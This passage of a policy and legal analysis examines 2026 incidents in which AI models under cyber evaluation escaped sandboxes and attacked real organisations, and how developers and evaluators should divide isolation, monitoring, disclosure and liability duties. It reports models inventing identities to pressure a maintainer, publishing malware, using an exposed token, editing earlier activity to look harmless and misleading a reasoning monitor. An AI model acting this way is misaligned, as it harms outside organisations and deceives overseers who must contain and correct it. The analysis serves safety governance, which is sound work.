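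The models in Irregular's tests did not need such skill to get online. Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented those incidents, and it is probably right. OpenAI's sandbox was isolated by design and still failed, which suggests that correct configuration alone will not contain the strongest models.

### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

UK AISI, by contrast, gave models internet access on purpose. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

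In the most serious sequence, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same exercise, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

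GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from a single run. It used an access token that another developer's agent had left exposed, and it set up a publicly accessible server containing attack code. OpenAI says that the server did not work and that there is no evidence anyone's system contacted it.

AISI's security team noticed the activity on 28 July, when data began leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team ended the runs and isolated the machines within about an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

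These runs make it harder to blame the Irregular break-ins entirely on a prompt that wrongly said there was no internet access. UK AISI had deliberately given its models internet access, and Mythos 5 still targeted real people. The institute is not certain when the model understood that its actions were real. As in three of Anthropic's cases, some of the models faced a task that seemed impossible, because an error in the prompt led them to believe no solution existed within the permitted scope. But Mythos 5 also overstepped in runs where it had correct instructions.

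## Which safety duties belong to the developer and which to the evaluator?

Before Irregular's tests began, someone should have confirmed that the test environment had no connection to the internet. Neither Irregular nor any of the developers has said publicly whose job that was. Anthropic lists several measures, on its own side and on Irregular's, that could have prevented the break-ins or made them less likely. When two companies can both run a check, each may assume the other has done it, so their agreement has to name the one responsible.

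Published guidance mostly doesn't specify how to divide safety duties between developers and evaluators. Hurel and colleagues say who is responsible for each of their security measures, but those measures protect the model from theft and tampering rather than protecting outsiders from the model. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of nine countries and the European Union, issued *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside evaluators. The guide doesn't cover tests of AI agents and refers readers elsewhere for advice on configuring a sandbox.

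In October, NIST (the US standards institute) and two other US government agencies, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, so developers and evaluators could each assume that a given practice is the other's job. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) named clarifying responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as future work, but did not include evaluators in that list.

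### Four principles that sometimes disagree

There are at least four reasonable grounds for giving a duty to one party:

- Control: the party that carries out a step answers for it.
- Knowledge: the party that knows about a danger must act on it or warn the other.
- Cheapest prevention: the duty goes to the party that can prevent the harm with the least cost and effort.
- Benefit: the party that gains from the test carries its burdens.

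The evaluator should check whether a fictional company's name matches a real domain. In the case where one did, Irregular had control because it chose the name. It could also have prevented the problem most easily, since one search would have protected every developer that used the scenario, while each developer would have had to search separately. Knowledge doesn't favor either side because nobody had noticed the domain. The developer stood to benefit from the test results, but that is a weak reason to make it check names it did not choose. The evaluator's duty recurs because someone can register a matching domain after the designers have checked.

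Responsibility for the prompt is harder to assign, because one company controls the wording and the other knows the environment. Anthropic calls it "our evaluation prompt", and it included the statement that Claude had no internet access. But the network was in Irregular's environment, so Irregular was better placed to check this. Neither company should have to answer for the whole prompt alone, because Anthropic can't easily see the facts about the environment and Irregular may not have written the wording. The sensible division is for the developer to answer for the wording and for the evaluator to confirm, before the first run, every fact about the environment that the prompt contains.

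Assigning a safety duty to whoever can most easily prevent the harm can be a mistake if it ignores the value of the test. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the models did. Only Anthropic could have left those safeguards on, and doing so would have taken almost no effort, but the test was meant to measure the model without them. A developer can therefore have good reason to remove a protection, but it should first make sure that something else provides the same protection. In these tests the sealed environment was supposed to do that, so Anthropic should have seen evidence that the environment was sealed before it switched the classifiers off.

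The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) controlled nearly every step of its July tests. It ran the practice networks, wrote the prompt and deliberately allowed internet access. It also knew of the general danger. AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* had warned that testing capable agents without adequate safeguards could put critical systems at risk. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough.

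Anthropic, however, knew more about Mythos 5, the model that caused most of the trouble. According to Anthropic, its earlier system cards had described motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic also knew that it had released the version of Mythos 5 that lacked the training on appropriate limits. An evaluator can read a system card but cannot take precautions against a tendency the developer has not described, so the developer should tell evaluators before a test how the model has misbehaved and what training it lacks. Because AISI controlled the network, it still had to contain the model.

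The AISI case also shows the limits of any division of duties. A single organisation was responsible for almost every step, so there could be no misunderstanding between companies, yet the unsanctioned actions went on for up to three days before anyone noticed.

Who benefits from a test is the least useful principle for deciding who should carry out a safety check, because nearly everyone benefits. The developer gets the results, the evaluator may get a fee, and the public may get a safer model. The principle is more useful for deciding who should pay. A developer that wants results in two or three days also limits the time for safety checks, and Irregular's chief executive mentioned time pressure when he explained the failure. The developer should pay for those checks and allow time for them, even when the evaluator carries them out.

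### The steps of a test

The table applies these principles to a test like Irregular's, in which a contracted evaluator runs the environment and the developer supplies the model. Most of what is known about who controlled each step comes from Anthropic and Irregular. OpenAI, Meta and Google have published much less about their arrangements.

| Step | Who controlled it in the Irregular tests | Who should hold it |
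|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets and names | Irregular | The evaluator, with a new check before each run |
| Configuring the network | Irregular ran the environment; how the two companies misunderstood each other is not public | The evaluator |
| Verifying isolation | Not public; neither company found the open connection | The evaluator tests it, and the developer sees the results before lowering safeguards |
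| Writing the prompt | Anthropic, by its own description; not stated for the other developers | The developer, with the evaluator confirming the facts |
| Lowering safeguards | The developer | The developer |
| Live monitoring | Not public; no live monitor caught the break-ins | The evaluator watches the network, and the developer watches the model |
| Reviewing transcripts | Anthropic generally checked a sample; Irregular also had logs | The developer scans them all, and the evaluator helps to judge the flagged ones |
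| Stopping a run | Anthropic stopped its own tests; Irregular later disabled the affected evaluation | Either party, without the other's consent |

The evaluator is the natural party to build the network because it knows what its scenario needs, and the developer is responsible for making sure a second person checks the configuration. Moving network configuration to the developer would not obviously be safer. After the incidents, Anthropic reviewed its recent internal evaluations and found misconfigured sandboxes that its own models had made use of, though none of these led to a break-in elsewhere.

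That second person is needed to verify isolation because an open connection goes unnoticed until a model uses it. The developer could do this without inspecting the whole scenario, by asking for a record showing that every machine in the environment had tried and failed to reach an outside address. The record would have to cover the target machines as well as the one the model starts on, because some of the Claude models got out through the targets.

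Both the developer and the evaluator should be able to stop a run, but a developer can stop only the runs of its own models. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations four days before it notified Irregular, which could disable a faulty scenario for every client.

### Anthropic's blameless review

In its July account, Anthropic said that many factors had contributed to the incidents but that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It linked this to the culture of blameless postmortems, which software companies hold after failures. The people involved explain what they did and what they knew at the time, and their employer promises not to punish them for it, so they have less reason to hide mistakes.

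A developer that fixes everything it can does not have to wait for agreement about who was at fault, and its fixes may still help when the next evaluator makes a different mistake. Anthropic concluded that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, and began adding others. Irregular could also work with Anthropic on the review without first defending itself, which probably helped.

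Anthropic committed only to fixing things as if it were responsible. It did not accept fault for the open connection or say which company had agreed to verify the isolation. Another developer that hires Irregular would want to know, because its own agreement might have the same gap.

Blameless reviews work best among colleagues, because their employer is still responsible to outsiders whatever the individuals did. A developer and an evaluator have no common employer, so if both decline to discuss fault, the organisations whose systems the models entered may find that nobody accepts responsibility. Compensation and contract terms have to settle that problem. The companies could protect their engineers from blame and still publish how they had divided the duties.

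In a commentary on the incidents, Sibenco argued that "outsourcing a function does not outsource responsibility for governing it". Under this distinction, Irregular can build and run a sandbox, but the developer is still responsible for choosing Irregular, asking how it contains models, and deciding to allow a model without its usual safeguards into the sandbox.

If the developer took on every duty, including designing the sandbox, choosing the targets and running the scenarios, it would control a test that is supposed to check its own work. The developer should therefore check the safety conditions, such as whether the network is sealed, and leave the choice of challenges to the evaluator.

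### What Anthropic asks of its partners

Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. By 31 August it had resumed them and asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Anthropic says it singled out this work because these organisations use models without the classifiers that protect the public versions, and because cyber evaluations reward a model for probing its surroundings and working around obstacles, often over many thousands of runs.

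By default, every evaluation should run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access and no outside connection except to the API, the interface through which the evaluator's software sends requests to the model. The API keys stay outside the sandbox, presumably so that the model cannot take them, and someone must verify the configuration before each evaluation. This is the practice that most directly addresses the open connection in Irregular's environment.

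Partners should also attack the sandbox before they rely on it. The model under test first analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People monitor the test closely with the internet disconnected, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. Checking the settings alone would not have stopped the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face, because they used a flaw that nobody knew about.

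Anthropic wants partners to test at length because a model with hundreds or thousands of runs has many chances to find a rare way out. A full-day check would take up a third to a half of Irregular's usual 48 to 72 hours. NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend testing controls with both people and AI systems, but would use AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems.

The partner must then confirm that the task is solvable in principle, since models that cannot reach their target often look elsewhere. Three of the four known Claude incidents began with a model that could not reach its target. A check at the start is not always enough, because a target can shut down during the run, as the research model's did.

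The requirement is also awkward for the hardest tests, such as Zero Energy and FrontierCyber. Nobody planted a weakness in them, so their designers may not know beforehand whether a solution exists. A better precaution for those tests would be to tell the model that it may give up, which worked in Anthropic's reruns of its research model.

Every prompt must state which targets, actions and parts of the network are in scope. Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If the claim is false, the model has reason to think any website it finds is part of the simulation. The instruction still applies if the connection turns out to be open.

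Anthropic's own experiments support giving clear instructions but also show that their effect fades. A reminder of the scope stopped Mythos 5 much less often when it came even three turns before the action, and a prompt at the start of a run may be hundreds of turns old by the time the model reaches the internet. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026), written mainly for the senior leaders who authorise such tests, warns against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. It also advises these leaders to test the emergency shutdown procedure.

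Partners should continuously monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic with a program that has been given the exercise's scope. If a run goes out of scope, the program should alert a person and end the exercise. Because Mythos 5's reasoning had misled one of Anthropic's own monitors, partners would do better to check the actions with a monitor that doesn't see the reasoning, and to use the reasoning as a separate source of warnings.

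These practices put most of the daily work on the evaluator, which fits the principle of control. Anthropic says it follows them in its own evaluations too. But the published list includes no routine checks by Anthropic that partners comply. In July, Anthropic had promised "more rigorous assurance work" with its vendors. Without some such checks, it could repeat the original mistake by assuming that a partner had sealed a sandbox because the partner had agreed to.

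### Reforms at Irregular, OpenAI and UK AISI

Irregular accepts several duties that the table gives to evaluators. It plans to document each challenge's set-up and assumptions with its customers, which would address the misunderstanding with Anthropic. It also wants a systematic review of every evaluation before each run, including a new search for real domains that match fictional names. It is expanding its manual review of what models do and setting up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment.

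Irregular also promised an open white paper on running cyber evaluations securely, and OpenAI said it would contribute. The paper does not appear to have come out by early December 2026, four months later. Until it does, outsiders can judge Irregular's reforms only from the short list in its August post.

OpenAI promised to review its outside testing, including how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards. The word "requests" implies that the evaluator argues for these changes and OpenAI decides, which is the right arrangement for safeguards that only OpenAI can lower. OpenAI also said it would bring together evaluators, government institutes and other developers to strengthen shared practices.

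UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it had tightened internet access, introduced monitoring during runs and changed how it designs evaluations, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. This first phase took about two months. A pause that long would be expensive for a commercial evaluator, which is another reason for developers to pay for safety work.

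### How many transcripts someone has to read

Before the incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but in general it ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its July search makes it possible to estimate how well sampling would have worked. The search found six bad runs among 141,006. If a reviewer reads a random share *f* of the transcripts and recognises every bad one, the chance of missing any particular bad run is 1 − *f*. The chance of finding at least one of the six is therefore approximately

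1 − (1 − *f*)^6

Finding one bad run would have been enough to raise the alarm, but not to identify every victim. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, and the other two organisations appeared in one run each. To identify all three, the sample would have to include both of those single runs and at least one of the four, which has a probability of *f*² × (1 − (1 − *f*)^4).

| Share read | Number of transcripts | Chance of finding at least one bad run | Chance of finding all three organisations |
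|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,101 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 39% | About 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 97.5% | About 137,500 | More than 99.9% | 95% |

People cannot carefully read 55,000 transcripts, some of which record more than a day of work. A program can scan them all, and it need not be very good to do better than sampling. A monitor that scanned every transcript but caught only half of the bad ones would have a 98% chance of finding at least one of the six and a 23% chance of finding all three organisations. It would therefore do better than a person who read 39% of the transcripts and missed nothing in them.

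That calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are unrelated. If a certain kind of reasoning can fool a monitor, that monitor will probably miss every run that contains it, so two different monitors are safer than one.

False alarms are the main difficulty. If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless runs, people would have to examine about 1,400 false alarms to find six real cases. The actual false-alarm rate could be much higher, because existing tools flag most of the attacks that a hacking test permits. A monitor needs information about which attacks the scenario allows, and the evaluator knows this best. UK AISI has released Transect, an open-source tool that it says helps evaluators follow an agent's work and decide what to investigate closely.

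Even a perfect transcript review comes too late to prevent harm. Real systems ran a malicious package from Mythos 5 within an hour of the package's release. Someone has to monitor the model while it is working, and the developer and evaluator can each see different activity. The evaluator runs the network, and in a sealed sandbox any successful connection to an unapproved outside address is a fault, regardless of the model's intent. An alarm on such connections would work without anyone judging which attacks are allowed, and it should produce few false alarms.

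The model usually runs on the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor what it writes and refuse further requests if something goes wrong. The developer can also use the same monitor for every evaluator and notice patterns that no single evaluator would see. Both companies should monitor, so that the developer's monitor still works if the evaluator's network alarm is misconfigured. A developer with access to the transcripts might train on the evaluator's questions, so the two should agree that it may use the transcripts only for safety.

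### What a test loses without the internet

Removing internet access makes a test safer but less like a real attack. Irregular argues that controlled access is sometimes critical because real attackers rely on the internet, and UK AISI allowed access for the same reason. Ghanem (2025) explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute had already moved away from public capture-the-flag challenges, partly because they were unrealistic. A model that fails in a sealed sandbox might succeed with a program that anyone can download, so a developer relying on the sealed test could release the model with too little protection.

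This problem affects failures much more than successes. If a model breaks into a well-defended practice network without internet access, having that access would not make the result less worrying. OpenAI rated Astra Critical even though Irregular had tested it without public internet access. Evaluators could therefore run the sealed test first, and ask for internet access only if the model fails and a success might change the developer's decision.

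There are also options between a sealed sandbox and the open internet. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict list of permitted addresses where possible, with all necessary traffic passing through a monitored gateway. An evaluator could also copy common tools into the sandbox beforehand. Neither option is completely safe, and the OpenAI models that reached Hugging Face got out through an intermediary much like a gateway. AISI already used detailed network controls in its other evaluations, and after the July incident it decided to build them into its cyber ranges. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

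The more realistic a simulation is, the more easily a model can mistake a real company for part of it. Anthropic points out that practice networks often include lifelike details, so a realistic target is not clear evidence that the target is real. Designers could reduce the confusion by giving the model a complete list of the addresses it may attack. The list might make the exercise feel more artificial, but Anthropic's prompts already told Claude that it was in a simulation, so those tests would have lost little realism.

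When a test needs internet access, the evaluator should explain what the scenario requires and the developer should decide whether to allow it, because the developer is also lowering the model's safeguards. Anthropic says it will work with the evaluator on unreleased models to work out whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its scope. If they cannot, the developer can keep the classifiers on or the evaluator can keep the network closed, but either choice leaves part of the model's ability unmeasured.

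## Who must fix and disclose a flaw found during an evaluation?

The simplest case is a model flaw that a contracted evaluator finds before release. Suppose the evaluator discovers a jailbreak that gets the model to write working malware. It reports the jailbreak privately to the developer, with the prompts and transcripts needed to reproduce it. The developer can repair the safeguards, delay the release, or release the model and accept the risk. That decision belongs to the developer because nobody else can change the model. The evaluator must report the flaw quickly and describe it accurately.

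This works less well when the developer accepts a risk that the evaluator considers serious. Under terms OpenAI released in November 2025, testers need its written approval to publish research on an unreleased model. A company that decides not to fix a flaw can therefore also keep it secret. People in software security have faced the same conflict for about three decades and have developed customs for handling it.

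### Coordinated disclosure in software

The usual practice for a weakness in a program is coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, the maker prepares a repair, and one of them then publishes the details so that users know to install the repair. If the weakness affects several makers, a neutral body such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University can pass the report to all of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that found that reports from outsiders greatly speed up repairs.

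OpenAI follows a version of this practice when it finds weaknesses in other companies' software. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), a security engineer reviews each finding, and the company then reports it privately to the maker. OpenAI sets no fixed deadline and usually publishes only with the maker's consent. But it reserves the right to publish without consent in several situations:

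- There is credible evidence that attackers are already using the weakness.
- OpenAI cannot reach the maker, or the maker seems unlikely to act.
- Publication is essential to protect OpenAI, its users, other people or the public interest.
- The law requires publication.

An evaluator testing OpenAI's models could reasonably ask for the same exceptions. They could take effect on the day of release, because an unreleased model usually puts fewer people at risk than a public one and the developer may still fix it. The developer would still decide how to handle the flaw, but it could not block a warning about a serious danger in a product people were using.

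### Why AI flaws are harder to close

A software fix can often remove a flaw completely, but a fix to a model may only make the failure rarer. Suppose a jailbreak works half the time and a new classifier cuts that to 2%. If each attempt is independent, someone who tries 50 times still has a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). The developer and evaluator therefore need to agree on a standard for a fix, such as a maximum success rate over a stated number of attempts. The evaluator should then rerun the test.

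Independent evaluators often cannot verify a fix. Developers can change a model on their own servers without showing users a new version number, so a researcher who can no longer reproduce a flaw may not know whether the developer fixed it.

The same flaw may also affect several developers, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards often works on similar models. The finder may then need to warn several competing companies, and each additional recipient could leak the technique before the others are ready. The first developer to hear of a flaw has little commercial reason to tell its rivals, and Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers do so.

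It can also be unclear whom to tell when people use a model through another company's product. Claude, for example, is available on Anthropic's website, through its API and inside products such as the code editor Cursor. A failure in Cursor could come from the model, Cursor's instructions to it or the surrounding software. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they need to know the model, version, access route and location to investigate a flaw, but most reporting forms ask only for the model's name. Someone who finds a flaw and can't tell what caused it should report it to both companies.

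### The 2025 proposal for flaw reports

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper with 34 authors from fields including machine learning, law and security, proposed adapting the customs of software disclosure to AI. Many researchers do not report the flaws they find, or they tell only one of the developers affected, according to Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, a summary of the paper. The proposal has four main parts:

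- A standard flaw report would identify the system, describe the flaw and how to reproduce it, and name the policies it violates. For harmful outputs, it would also state how often they appear.
- Developers would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers unless there was evidence that they had broken the company's testing rules. Such a promise is called a safe harbour. Without one, a ban on "reverse engineering" in a product's terms of service can discourage legitimate research.
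- Developers would pay bounties for safety flaws as well as security flaws, and would let researchers report anonymously.
- A Disclosure Coordination Center would receive reports and pass them to every company affected.

Most of this would help independent evaluators rather than contracted ones, who already have permission to attack the model and a contact at the developer. A contracted evaluator could still use the coordination centre when a flaw affects other companies' models, but only if its contract allowed it to share the finding.

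### FLARE-AI

Longpre and several colleagues from the 2025 paper then helped build FLARE-AI, an open-source reporting system. They first compared 12 existing systems and consulted 49 experts, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only three of the 12 allowed anonymous reports. One form had seven fields and another had 53, so a researcher who wanted to warn several organisations had to provide different information to each.

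The first questions in FLARE-AI are whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it. The answers determine which questions follow. Only six fields are required, although a detailed report can fill up to 30. Another question covers child sexual abuse material, and the system directs those reports to specialist authorities because possessing the evidence can be illegal.

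FLARE-AI then produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can download or send to any of dozens of developers, government agencies and databases. The system keeps no central store of reports, so attackers cannot steal a collection of unfixed flaws from it.

In a small trial, security researchers used early prototypes to report real flaws they had already found. They pointed out ambiguous terms and asked for an "unknown" option, and the team made changes in response. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs.

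### Which developers protect researchers

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that cover AI, but these have significant limits. Anthropic's model-safety bounty is open only to invited researchers. OpenAI's programme focuses mainly on security flaws and has a separate form for harmful content. Google recognises four kinds of prompt attack but accepts only three under its programme.

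A developer that invites people to report flaws may not promise them legal protection. The FLARE-AI survey compares reporting systems on anonymity, scope and sharing, but not on safe harbour. Before they start, researchers still have to read each programme's rules to find out whether the developer promises not to sue.

At the 2024 workshop that Stanford HAI reported on, Ilona Cohen, chief legal officer of HackerOne, said that the bounty programmes it runs for other companies have reduced participants' legal risks. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council also said there that legal protections for software security testing needed to extend explicitly to research on other AI risks, such as bias and harmful outputs. A researcher may therefore be better protected when looking for a way to steal data than when testing whether a model discriminates.

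### One faulty environment and four clients

Irregular's difficulty in July 2026 was working out how much it could tell each client, the victims and the public about the others. It knew which developers' models had used its faulty test environment and how to contact them, so better forms and bounties would not have helped much.

The four developers disclosed their break-ins separately over seven weeks, starting with Anthropic on 30 July and ending with Google on 18 September. Irregular published its account in mid-August.

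The private warnings came faster. Irregular told OpenAI within two days of hearing from Anthropic. OpenAI says Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other developers. Irregular's duty of confidentiality to its clients evidently did not prevent a private warning. It is not publicly known whether Irregular also warned clients whose models had not broken into anything.

Anthropic identified its break-ins on 24 July but did not notify Irregular for another three days. This earlier delay may have mattered more, because Irregular could have run the same environment for other clients in the meantime.

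On 25 July, UK AISI also began testing Mythos 5 with open internet access. By then Anthropic knew that Mythos 5 had published malware on the real internet. Anthropic's July account mentions notices to Irregular, the affected organisations and PyPI, but none to other evaluators. A prompt warning might have persuaded AISI to turn off internet access before the model began targeting real people. AISI's own private notice was not especially quick either, since AISI detected the activity on 28 July and OpenAI says it heard from AISI on 3 August.

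### What confidentiality protects

An evaluator has good reasons to keep its clients' secrets. Its transcripts may reveal an unreleased model's abilities, and its clients compete with one another. Developers will share less with an evaluator that might publish their problems without warning. Early publicity can also hurt the victims. If a model got into a website through a weak password, anyone who learns which website it was can try the same thing.

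However, confidentiality did not require Irregular to wait for its clients before warning others about its environment. The fault was in Irregular's own system, so it could have told every client that the environment had an open internet connection without naming the model that had used it. Software suppliers regularly warn all their customers about a weakness without saying whose computers it affected first.

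A public warning is harder to make anonymous because Irregular has few clients of this kind. If Irregular had said in early August that a fourth developer was affected, reporters would have had a short list of candidates. This may explain why, as Martin reported, Irregular would not say whether other clients had the same problem.

Irregular's mid-August account is harder to justify because it implied that every affected developer had already spoken publicly, when Google had not. A duty of confidentiality can justify silence about a client, but not a statement that misleads readers about how many developers were affected.

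The post also gave no total number of incidents and no dates, which left outsiders little to check. The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, who objected that several incidents with a shared cause are still several incidents. UK AISI, by contrast, named the models in its own incident, counted their unsanctioned actions and said when it had detected them. Disclosing these details was probably easier for AISI because it does not depend on developers' fees.

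### Did Google need to tell the public?

Google judged that its incidents did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026). There is a reasonable case for that view. Google says it contacted the affected companies and worked with Irregular on changes to the tests. Sabin reports that Gemini stopped when it detected that it had reached real companies. Other developers had described the open connection by September, so a fourth account would have done little to improve safety.

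But the other cases were discovered because OpenAI had publicly disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. If it had told only Hugging Face, Irregular's connection might have stayed open longer. Google benefited from its competitors' openness, and nobody would get that benefit if every developer stayed silent.

Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies decide how, when and what to report after an incident, although governments are demanding change. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* concludes that existing reporting rules do not reliably lead to reports or independent investigations. Until they do, the contract between developer and evaluator will often determine who hears about a problem.

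Another evaluator, Trajectory Labs, handled disclosure quite differently after an incident in October 2026. During one of its evaluations, AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, and impersonated its staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that the agents accessed no private data. Epoch and Trajectory published separate accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, notes that Trajectory described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

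Neely thinks each organisation was more careful because it knew the other would publish. Many victims would rather not be named, so this approach won't always work. But a victim that wants to speak should be able to, and the evaluator should give it the facts it needs.

### Model notice terms

A contract can protect a client's secrets and still allow fast warnings if it separates information about the fault from information about the client. The client would agree in advance that the evaluator may share the cause of the fault, the dates and the necessary precautions. The client's name, model and transcripts would stay confidential at first. The table lists a suggested sender and deadline for each notice, with the deadlines based partly on how quickly the parties acted in 2026.

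| What happens | Who gives notice | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone suspects that a run has reached an outside system | Whichever party notices | The other party, and both stop related runs | The same day |
| The evaluator learns of a fault in a shared environment | The evaluator | Every client that has used the environment | 24 hours |
| A model acts dangerously outside a test's scope | The developer | Every evaluator testing that model with lowered safeguards | 24 hours |
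| Either party identifies an outside organisation that a model entered | The developer, or the evaluator if the developer misses the deadline | The organisation, and any service the model misused | 24 hours |
| The evaluator finds a serious model flaw | The evaluator | The developer, which must give a written decision before release | 24 hours |

The deadlines are demanding but realistic. Anthropic stopped its tests on the day it found suspicious transcripts, so it could have sent Irregular a short message that evening. Some early warnings will be false alarms, but pausing a test for a day does much less harm than another break-in. The contract should also cover near-misses. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of an incident without causing one. An open connection that no model has used yet would qualify.

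The developer should notify the victims because it knows what its model did, and a message from a well-known company is less likely to look like a hoax. The first message can be brief if it identifies the system the model entered and the passwords to change. The evaluator should then check its network logs for activity by other clients' models. Several models attacked the real domain in Irregular's exercise, and a victim that heard from only one developer might have repaired only part of the damage.

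Each party should keep a full set of transcripts and network logs until the victims and any investigators have finished with them. This should override any clause that requires the evaluator to destroy its data after the test. Victims should receive the parts that concern their own systems. An outside investigator should see everything, including runs that the developer's search did not flag, because Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs that contained its fourth incident. Irregular has called for the parties to agree in advance on a framework for sharing transcripts.

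The contract could require publication within 30 days of the first notice to a victim. Anthropic published within three days of notifying its victims, and OpenAI within six days of hearing from Irregular, so 30 days leaves room for a more complicated investigation. The parties could extend the deadline if a victim had not yet fixed the weakness. The published account should state the cause, the dates, the number of incidents and the number of organisations affected.

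After that date, either party could publish without the other's approval. The developer could remove trade secrets, and victims could stay anonymous. A client could stay unnamed for longer, but the evaluator would still include its incidents in the total. Under these terms, Irregular could have reported at the end of August that four developers' models were involved, without naming Google.

The same 30-day rule is too rigid for a model flaw, because a repair may take longer and publication could help attackers. When the developer makes its decision, it should agree on a date with the evaluator. OpenAI's exceptions for other companies' software could apply if the developer then fails to act. The evaluator should also be free to warn other developers privately if the flaw is likely to affect their models.

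These terms work only if an evaluator uses them with every client, since one client's refusal could block a warning to the rest. A developer could hire a less demanding evaluator instead. But Irregular has tested models for at least four of the largest developers, and a firm that several competitors rely on is well placed to insist on the same terms for all of them.

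## Who is liable when a test harms an outsider?

If an OpenAI employee had broken into Hugging Face by hand, prosecutors could have charged the employee and possibly the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the published accounts of the break-in would read like a criminal indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent" (Johnson, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). But a model is not a legal person, so nobody can prosecute or sue it. Prosecutors and victims have to connect the break-in to something people at the developer or evaluator did or failed to do.

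### What US hacking law requires about intent

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It protects practically any computer connected to the internet. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, discuss four offences that a break-in by a model might fit:

- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it
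- accessing a computer without authorisation in order to defraud someone
- knowingly sending code that intentionally causes damage
- intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage

The models' actions closely match parts of this list. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, downloaded users' email addresses from a real company. But it is hard to find a person who had the necessary state of mind. Johnson quotes Justice Department guidance that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised.

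In the Irregular tests, the staff meant the models to attack machines in the exercise, and Anthropic says neither company knew about the open connection. Criminal law sometimes transfers a guilty intention from one victim to another, as when someone shoots at one person and hits a bystander. But people who attack a practice network with its owner's permission have no guilty intention to transfer.

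A prosecutor might instead point to the model's reasoning. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its malicious package on the real internet would be a real attack, and later published it. But a company's intent normally comes from its employees, and no court has decided whether it can come from a model. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that a model's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies" (Tucker, *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, 2026). Leonard Bailey, a former head of the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the current statute.

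### The argument from recklessness

Cohen and colleagues think a case is possible against a company that gives a highly capable model the task of exploiting software, switches off its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet, because the company might be recklessly disregarding a known risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly.

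The weak point in Cohen and colleagues' argument is that the offence they rely on requires intentional access. Recklessness is enough only for the damage. A company that carelessly let a model out was reckless about the access, so the offence doesn't cover it.

Cohen and colleagues cite two cases that might help a prosecutor. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose program had copied itself across university, government and military computers without further instructions. The court held that the government did not have to prove he intended the damage. He did intend the access, because he had written the program to enter other people's computers. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court allowed a car owner's claim over a remote software update that Porsche had deliberately sent to its customers' cars and that had caused unintended damage.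 Neither defendant thought the program was confined to its own machines.

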